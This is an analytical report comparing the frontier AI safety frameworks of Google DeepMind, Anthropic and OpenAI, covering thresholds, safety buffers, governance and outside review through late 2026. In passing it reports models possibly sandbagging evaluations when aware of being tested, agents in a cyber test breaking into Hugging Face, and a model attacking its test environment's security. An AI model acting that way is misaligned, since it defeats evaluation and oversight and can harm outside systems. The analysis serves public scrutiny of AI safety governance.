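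Most response plans consist mainly of safeguards. But if Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Adjusting a threshold that triggers too early is reasonable, but this rule also lets Google change the threshold after seeing the result, which fixing it in advance is supposed to prevent. The framework does not require Google to publish such changes or its reasons for them.

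Once a model reaches a tracked or critical level, Google may release it externally only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the residual risk. This is an internal permission requirement, but the framework does not name the body or its members. For misuse risks, the requirement covers only external releases, so Google's own staff can use the model before then. For risks from automated AI research, it also covers high-risk internal uses, such as having the model build the company's security systems. Google recommends stronger protection against model theft at critical levels, but it can accept weaker protection that it judges adequate.

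When Google assesses the residual risk of misuse, it can consider what its competitors have released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, criminals gain little from Google's model. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges the related problem that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

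### An aim to tell governments

The framework makes informing governments an aim, not a duty. If Google judges that a model has reached a critical level that "poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims "to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", but only "where it will facilitate safety of frontier AI". The information may include test results and plans for safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) already described this as an aim in February.

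A model does not meet these conditions if it has crossed only an alert threshold, or if it has reached a critical level but Google considers its safeguards adequate. Under this clause, a government would mostly hear about a model whose safeguards were missing or had failed. By then, the government would have missed the months in which it could have compared Google's results with its own intelligence about attackers.

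### How far below the critical level the alarm should be

Google calls the distance between an alert threshold and a critical level a safety buffer. The framework has no formula for it, but the main quantities are how fast models improve and how long the company waits between tests. A useful buffer also has to cover the time needed to prepare safeguards:

*buffer = improvement per month × (months between tests + months to prepare safeguards)*

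Suppose that 80 points on a cyber test corresponds to the critical level. Models improve by 3 points a month, the company tests every four months, and safeguards take two months to prepare. The buffer is 3 × (4 + 2) = 18 points, so the alert threshold should be at 62. A model that scores 61 falls just below the threshold. Four months later its successor scores 73 and triggers the alert, which leaves the company a little over two months to prepare safeguards before a model reaches 80.

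If progress doubles to 6 points a month and the company leaves the alert threshold at 62, a model could score 61 without triggering an alert, and its successor could score 85 by the next test, which is past the critical level. The table shows how the alert threshold would have to change, with two months allowed for safeguards in every row.

| Improvement per month | Months between tests | Buffer | Alert threshold |
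|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4 | 18 points | 62 |
| 6 points | 4 | 36 points | 44 |
| 6 points | 1 | 18 points | 62 |
| 12 points | 1 | 36 points | 44 |

More frequent testing can make up for faster progress only to a point. Even with continuous testing, progress of 12 points a month would require a 24-point buffer, because the safeguards still take two months. The buffer should be wider if the tests tend to underestimate what a model can do.

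Under the framework, Google may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the speed of progress makes the buffer between alert thresholds and critical levels inadequate. However, the framework describes alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than critical levels, which would be enough only if progress were slow or tests were frequent.

### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4 Argon

Google's findings on its Gemini models became more serious between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the company wrote that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could generate detailed technical knowledge about CBRN weapons and "provides uplift in some stages of some harm journeys". Uplift is help beyond what people could get without generative AI, and a harm journey is the steps leading to an attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper on detecting misuse, quotes the 2025 statement.

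A model that helps with only some stages of an attack can raise the overall chance of success by a little or a lot. Suppose an attack has four stages, with chances of success of 50%, 10%, 10% and 20%, or 0.1% overall. A model that doubles the chance at both of the 10% stages quadruples the overall chance to 0.4%. Whether that amounts to severe expected harm depends on how many people attempt the attack and how many would die if it succeeded. Evidence that a model helps with some stages therefore justifies further evaluation, but is a poor basis for deciding whether to release the model.

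Google measures the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks in terms of cost. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company studied several high-impact attacks, worked with specialists to estimate the cost of each step, and considered how far foreseeable AI could reduce those costs. In an invented example, an attack costs $1 million, including $600,000 to find a way in. A model that halves the cost of that step makes the attack 30% cheaper, so the same budget would pay for about 43% more attacks.

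Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was more capable at cyber tasks and also reached the threshold, but Google concluded that the model did not provide enough uplift to reach the critical level. Google continued to apply safeguards, according to the passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

Once one model has crossed an alert threshold, the company learns little from seeing the next one cross it. It needs to know how much of the buffer is left. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has three colours above green, each of which can bring a stronger response. Google could divide its buffer similarly and require a deeper evaluation or an outside opinion at each mark.

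Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. The company could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model was "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information, along with a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model at this tracked level can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes these findings from the executive summary of Google's safety report.

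The framework requires a safety case only for a model that has reached a critical level. Under the framework, a model's risk is acceptable if Google's assessment indicates that it has reached no tracked or critical level. There is no separate rule for a model that might have reached one. Google added safeguards for Argon without declaring that it had crossed any of these levels. That was cautious, but outsiders cannot tell from the word "approaching" which of the framework's procedures Google considered compulsory.

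Further evaluation of Argon included independent external testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report also examines whether Argon recognised the CBRN tests as tests and deliberately did badly on them. According to thezvi, Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier models, and the evidence on how far this affects its results is mixed. If this awareness lowers its scores, Argon is closer to the critical levels than it appears.

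Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, although some components of the work are becoming automated. The lower of the two critical levels for this risk applies only after a model has been used to speed up AI progress substantially. Google could therefore confirm that a model had reached that level only once the acceleration was under way, which makes an alert threshold especially important for this risk.

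Google released Argon in stages, starting with trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. Google said it would give them and its own internal teams a version without cyber guardrails. Internal and external red teams tested the safeguards for the wider release, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reports that Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. The government could therefore learn about Argon even though the framework's clause on informing governments covers only unmitigated risks.

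Two weeks after making Argon widely available, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon scored 71% and Argon 68% on CWE-bench, a test of fixing security flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. The difference is small and the test measures defensive skill, so these scores are weak evidence about how fast the danger is growing. The short interval is more relevant, because a buffer designed for several months between models could be wrong for a company that announces them weeks apart.

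Under its framework, Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, but reassesses a later version only if it is materially more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. Google treats two systems as versions of one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, because a series of modest upgrades could use up the buffer if it compared each version only with the one before.

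Google may also skip the full assessment for small, private releases to trusted testers if its governance function accepts the residual risk. Limiting access reduces the risk, but a release to all 650 of Fairwind's partners would be hard to call small.

### Google as judge of its own results

The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the April version an improvement for its tracked levels and stronger security. But it calls the new governance section "thin" and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with "limited external accountability". The governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews without specifying who conducts them or what happens when they disagree.

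The main problem with the test reports is now unclear results rather than length. The Argon report has 217 pages, yet thezvi often could not tell what its scores meant. Some comparisons used Gemini 3.8 Flash and others Gemini 3.1 Pro, apparently so that Argon always came out ahead. The separate model card states that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which is hard to evaluate without knowing the thresholds. If a report gave the alert threshold, the model's score and the critical level for each test, readers could work out the remaining buffer.

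Google also decides when to publish test results, because the framework sets no deadline. It dated the Argon report October 2026, after the first defenders began to get access on 30 September. A short delay does little harm when the first users are vetted professionals, but it would matter more if the public already had access.

Google gives reasons for its approach that partly answer these criticisms. It acknowledges in the framework that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. In the Argon report, it says it expanded its reporting because capabilities are advancing quickly and the risks call for more transparency and accountability. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has also proposed a standards body to review models before release, as Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for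 frontier AI* reports.

Subjective judgement is a good reason to involve more people, but not to leave the final decision to the company that wants to release the model. Under the framework, external testers cannot delay a release. In thezvi's view, the broad assessments AI companies now favour work if a company has a strong safety culture, but fail completely if its leaders only want to appear safe. He considers the three major laboratories' decisions reasonable so far, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

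## Anthropic: board approval and outside review of risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names the body that accepts a model's risk, whereas Google does not. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and one other officer approve a periodic Risk Report. The directors, a separate group of trustees or outside reviewers also take part in some circumstances. Version 3.4 of the policy, which appears to be the latest, took effect on 8 July.

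### How the promise to pause became a promise to report

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Each capability threshold had its own required safeguards. If a model crossed a threshold before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to hold the model back.

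Anthropic still had a good deal of discretion. In October 2024 it changed its threshold for models that can copy themselves and act on their own to a "checkpoint". Reaching it would trigger further evaluation but would not automatically require stricter safeguards, because Anthropic no longer thought that abilities at that level needed them. It also dropped a fixed buffer between its tests and its thresholds because it could not predict precisely how large the buffer should be.

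By early 2026 the company had difficulty telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

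Version 3.0 replaced the general promise to pause two weeks later. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately what it thinks every developer should do. It does not commit to following the second list alone. Two conditional promises to delay development or release remain:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
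- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

If three competitors are close to building a highly capable model, and two are careful but the third is careless, neither promise applies. Anthropic could still choose to pause, as it made explicit in version 3.1, but the policy would not require it. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

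### Who writes and approves a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do, the safeguards and the residual risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The reports cover known and new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

Anthropic's own experts write the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Ordinarily, both bodies have only a right to be told of the decision.

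At least 200 employees also receive the full report. Until July, Anthropic's policy was to give it to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a lightly redacted version. Employees who see the evidence can tell whether the public summary is misleading, and they can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously.

Anthropic can release a new model before the next Risk Report, but if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases the model. For a model that only its own staff use, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the risks significantly exceed those of earlier models. If staff start using a model on 1 September and Anthropic makes that determination on 20 September, the analysis is due by 20 October, and staff can use the model throughout. The US military, by contrast, requires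 an official to accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it.

### What brings in the board, the Trust or outsiders

| Trigger | Who decides that it applies | Added step | Can the step stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic's case rests *partly* on marginal risk | Anthropic | The report must compare competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe Anthropic's efforts to warn the public | No |
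| Marginal risk plays a *major role* in the decision to proceed | Anthropic | The board and the Trust must both approve the report | Yes, if either refuses |
| The report covers a "highly capable" model *and* is "significantly redacted" | Anthropic for the first condition; the officer, chief executive, board or Trust for the second | External review | No |
| The Trust asks for a review | The Trust | External review of all or part of the report, public or private | No |

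Marginal risk is the risk a company's models add to the risk that competitors' models already create. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would create a 3 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year if it were the only one of its kind, and that competitors' models already create a 5 in 10,000 chance. Most criminals who would use the new model could use a competitor's instead, so releasing it raises the total only to 5.2 in 10,000. A company that defends the release by pointing to the added 0.2 in 10,000 is making a marginal-risk argument.

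When an argument matters enough, Anthropic's directors and trustees must both approve it, while Google can use the same reasoning without asking anyone outside its governance body. The trustees' separate consent is particularly useful because they do not profit from the release.

The weakness is that the policy gives no test for what counts as a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, so the officer can decide whether the final say passes to the board and the Trust, despite being one of the two people who would lose it. Anthropic can also avoid the question by arguing that its safeguards reduce the model's own risk from 3 in 10,000 to 0.3 in 10,000. It then doesn't need to mention competitors, and the executives can approve the report alone.

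No report appears to have needed the board's and the Trust's approval so far. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its ratings for two of the four dangers, but neither went above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is. The post also notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. If directors had approved the previous report, they would have relied on the same mistaken picture of the safeguards.

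### When a model counts as highly capable

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It can cross in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, "dramatic acceleration", requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
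- Automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computation.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computation and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so the rate has doubled when one year brings an 81-fold gain, rather than an 18-fold one.

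Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again on 8 July, a week before the end of the period covered by the August report. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year, would now improve by 5 without AI's help, and still improve by 10 with it. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would be otherwise, but the rate is the same as before, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that the two effects may continue to cancel out. They may also stop cancelling out, and the warning would then come late.

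The second condition for a compulsory review is that the report is significantly redacted, meaning it leaves out so much important information that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The condition is met if any one of the four people or bodies in the table thinks so.

Reviewers in a compulsory review must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The comments could therefore appear 37 days after the directors receive the report. The reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including whether the redactions were reasonable. They cannot delay a release. (The suspension of Fable 5 in 2026 came from the US government.)

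Version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust a role in this process on 29 April 2026. The Trust can now request a review, it must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The power to request a review is the most valuable because it does not depend on Anthropic concluding that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Trust had not used this power for the August report and says it should next time. The board approves changes to the policy and must consult the Trust, but the Trust cannot veto them.

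### What METR's reviews found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since before version 3.0. It started with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic prepared a revised version during the process. METR then looked at parts of both Risk Reports:

| Part of the report | Review published | Access | Main result |
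|---|---|---|---|
| February, automated research | 8 May | The report and other non-public material | Evidence inadequate, though METR agreed that the risk was very low |
| August, sabotage by AI | 20 October | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither |
| August, automated research | 5 November | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the models may already have crossed the threshold |

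The February report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. It accepted the report's conclusion only because other evidence, including its own tests, had appeared since the model's release. A board that read only the report would have lacked good reasons to accept that conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

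The October review was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a serious weakness, because readers would probably never learn of a review the company had blocked. This review was voluntary, since Anthropic had not declared any model highly capable. In a compulsory review, a veto would also conflict with the freedom the policy gives reviewers.

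METR's November findings were more awkward for Anthropic. The company had told the public in August that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. At that rate, one year produces as much progress as 1.97 years did before, about eleven days short of the two-year threshold. Given how uncertain such estimates are, "less than 2" was accurate but misleading.

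METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disputed only whether they were safely below the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they were safely below it.

The review appeared 83 days after the report. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models, which METR called Model 3 and Model 4. METR examined both in a broader 11-week investigation. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that the cause was not faster growth in training computation, a source of acceleration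 that the threshold excludes.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal trade secrets and help others go faster. He accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR was at least able to disclose that redactions existed and which kinds of evidence they covered.

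### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had already concluded from the assessment that the threshold looked crossed. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced Anthropic but does not prove it, since the company had warned on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

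Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This avoids the delay that made bank capital a late warning. Anthropic had admitted in the prospectus that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But the public cannot check the forecasts, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how fast it expected progress to become.

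The external review rule is also hard to apply to a forecast. External review is compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable *model*. The day before the declaration, Anthropic published a system card (its report on a new model's abilities and safety) for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic wrote there that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. If the company has met the threshold but none of its existing models has, it could argue that the rule does not yet apply. That argument would be hard to defend, because Anthropic's plans for this threshold separately include review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

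Those plans also include ambitious security research, recording and monitoring all critical AI development inside the company, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic met another goal before the declaration, which was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that does at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It marked this goal as achieved on 6 October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The plans don't require Anthropic to stop training while it works on the rest.

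### Evaluators who do not wait for a threshold

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company as part of chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. The evaluators' access does not depend on whether a model crosses a threshold or how much of a report Anthropic redacts. They could therefore investigate a disputed crossing before Anthropic reaches its own conclusion, which the compulsory review rule does not provide for.

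McCandlish described METR's autumn investigation as separate from this arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues also began work before Anthropic announced the details and did not have the access it described, but they expect different terms in future. No findings from the embedded evaluators appear to be public yet. The evaluators' value will depend largely on whether they can publish an unwelcome conclusion without Anthropic's consent.

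### The dispute over dropping the pause

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that lists of required controls were too rigid for future models, and now prefers to require a convincing argument that the risk is contained. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the new measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

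Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's record, objects that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes him in a debate that began over a draft bill the company had shared with Congress. Calvin also criticises the separate framework that Anthropic wrote alongside its policy, which he considers weaker and which has no binding rules on internal use. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including a delay to its Mythos model, and thezvi agrees that they were substantial. However, examples of Anthropic sometimes choosing caution do not address Calvin's complaint that it is no longer required to do so.

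The old promise was weaker than it looks in hindsight, because Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and could rewrite the thresholds. In November it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, but this did not require the company to stop anything. This fits the argument that a company has less reason to hide a crossing when the response is mild, although a critic could fairly reply that the admission had little consequence for Anthropic.

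Critics are right that the lost commitment was valuable in itself, because under the old policy an employee or journalist could ask whether the required safeguards were in place and, if not, why training continued. Now Anthropic can reach its threshold, fall short of its own recommendations for the industry and continue without breaking the policy. The reviews have better informed the public, and METR's work probably made it harder for the company to claim it was below the threshold. Only the requirement for approval by the board and the Trust gives anyone the power to refuse, and that requirement depends on how the executives justify their decision.

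Soon after its listing, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company wanted time to improve its protection against model theft and its standards for the models' behaviour, and moved dozens of employees to security and monitoring work. Amodei called the decision precautionary and said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. He may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, but he did not make the restart conditional on anyone else's agreement.

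## OpenAI: a model that reached the Critical level

OpenAI has a rule that Google and Anthropic lack. If a model reaches one of OpenAI's highest capability thresholds, called Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it released the model two days later.

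### High and Critical

The rule is part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, simplified here, for each of three dangers.

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps novices create known threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
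| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

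A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, partly because it might be able to break into OpenAI's own systems. A model that reaches the High level for weapons or cyberattacks needs security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. If it reaches High for cyberattacks, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own harmful actions before employees use it on a large scale.

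The framework gives examples of adequate safeguards for the High level but none for Critical. OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical.

One sign that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A generation that took 20 weeks would then take four. After three months at that speed, OpenAI's models would have advanced by about three generations, so OpenAI would confirm the danger late if it relied on this sign. The other sign, a research agent that outperforms human scientists, could give an earlier warning.

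Staff first run automated tests, with pass marks set beforehand, to help decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the model needs further study (a "deep dive"), such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group examines a second report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions.

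### Who decides, and what the board must hear

The Safety Advisory Group only advises. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Company leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. It can make decisions without the group's participation, which OpenAI explains by saying that the group should not be able to "filibuster".

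The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, is above the executives. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course, though decisions do not need its approval beforehand. The framework does not give the committee these powers separately.

The framework does not explicitly require executives to report any event to the committee, even a model reaching Critical, or to wait a set number of days before a release. Suppose the chief executive approves a release on Monday for Wednesday, and the committee sees the file on Friday. The board could still make OpenAI withdraw the model, since users reach it through the company's servers, but it could not undo an attack already carried out with it. By comparison, Anthropic must send each Risk Report to its directors,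 though usually after the executives have decided.

Employees can check the process to some extent by requesting a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and by reporting suspected violations.

### The promised rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The reasons included Astra and an incident in July, when OpenAI agents in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

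OpenAI appears not to have released a new version by early December, so version 2, dated 15 April 2025, is still in force. When OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements in May, it called version 2 "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had expected to update version 2 before any model reached Critical, but it was still using that version in September when it assessed Astra, the first model to do so.

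### What OpenAI did about Astra

The table compares the framework's requirements at each step with measures that it does not spell out.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What the framework required | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra has reached Critical | Work on stronger safeguards, even without a formal finding | A public announcement, and a promise of tests by government agencies and safety organisations |
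| 18 August | OpenAI reports on its pauses | Extra safeguards during the development of any model that it forecasts will reach Critical | A two-week pause in some training of all its latest models intended for release |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | A halt until it has specified Critical safeguards, then adequate safeguards during development | Publication of its main evidence before the release |
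| 3 September | Release begins | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a public account of the testing | Monitoring of the model's own actions whenever outside users let it use tools |

OpenAI announced its first finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after reaching it. The company paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and continued the work that did.

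The training pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. It followed both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned run and introduced a rule for stopping suspicious activity. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

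OpenAI responded earlier than US bank regulators often did, because it acted on a possibility instead of waiting for a confirmed result. The response also delayed work. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August because OpenAI had to move them to more secure systems first.

### Evidence for the Critical level

OpenAI set out its case in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model may have seen the answers in training, which could have inflated its score, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web code. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two unknown flaws while doing so. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected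 operating system.

The threshold refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few, so a company that wanted a lower rating could have argued that the model fell short. OpenAI deserves credit for making the stricter judgement. But it had little reason to dispute the word "many", because the designation had little downside by then. The same post declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

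### Whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule

Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to stop developing Astra from the moment the model reached Critical until Critical safeguards had been specified in writing. OpenAI did not stop all development. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale work. On 28 August, four days before it designated Astra as Critical, it restarted the large training run it had held back.

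OpenAI can defend this in two ways. First, until 1 September it had not formally found that Astra was at Critical, so the halt rule did not yet apply. Second, by that date it had new security requirements and had described the two dangers its safeguards must address: attackers who misuse the model, and harmful actions the model takes by itself. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or to have anyone else approve it.

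This is a reasonable reading, but it makes the halt rule very weak. A company can do all its preparation while the finding is still provisional, then announce the finding and the solution on the same day. Twenty-five days passed between the first warning and the designation, but the halt rule, the strictest in the framework, never visibly stopped anything. Because there is no written Critical standard, it is also hard to tell which of Astra's safeguards were required and which were voluntary.

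It is also unclear who made these decisions. In the posts of 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI writes only "we". It does not report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board's committee reviewed the release. Under the framework, the decision belonged to chief executive Sam Altman or his delegate. On 9 August, Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reported that Altman had written on X that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available and did not want to keep powerful models "to a chosen few". Altman, the likely decision-maker, had therefore announced his aim more than three weeks before OpenAI declared the safeguards adequate, though a bad test result might still have changed the decision.

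### What the limited release limited

Most users got a version that refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing code to show that a flaw can be exploited, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The limits thus applied mainly to cyber tasks, and OpenAI described Astra at its release as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

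The model's refusals are one layer of protection. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with ten tries would get past the refusals at least once with this probability:

*Astra: 1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%*

*Sol: 1 − 0.59¹⁰ ≈ 99.5%*

Real attempts are not independent, and the prompts were unusually hard. Still, the calculation illustrates why OpenAI also investigates suspicious accounts and uses programs that block dangerous requests.

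The evidence on Astra's own behaviour was better. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very difficult cyber tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, on 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that such results do not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

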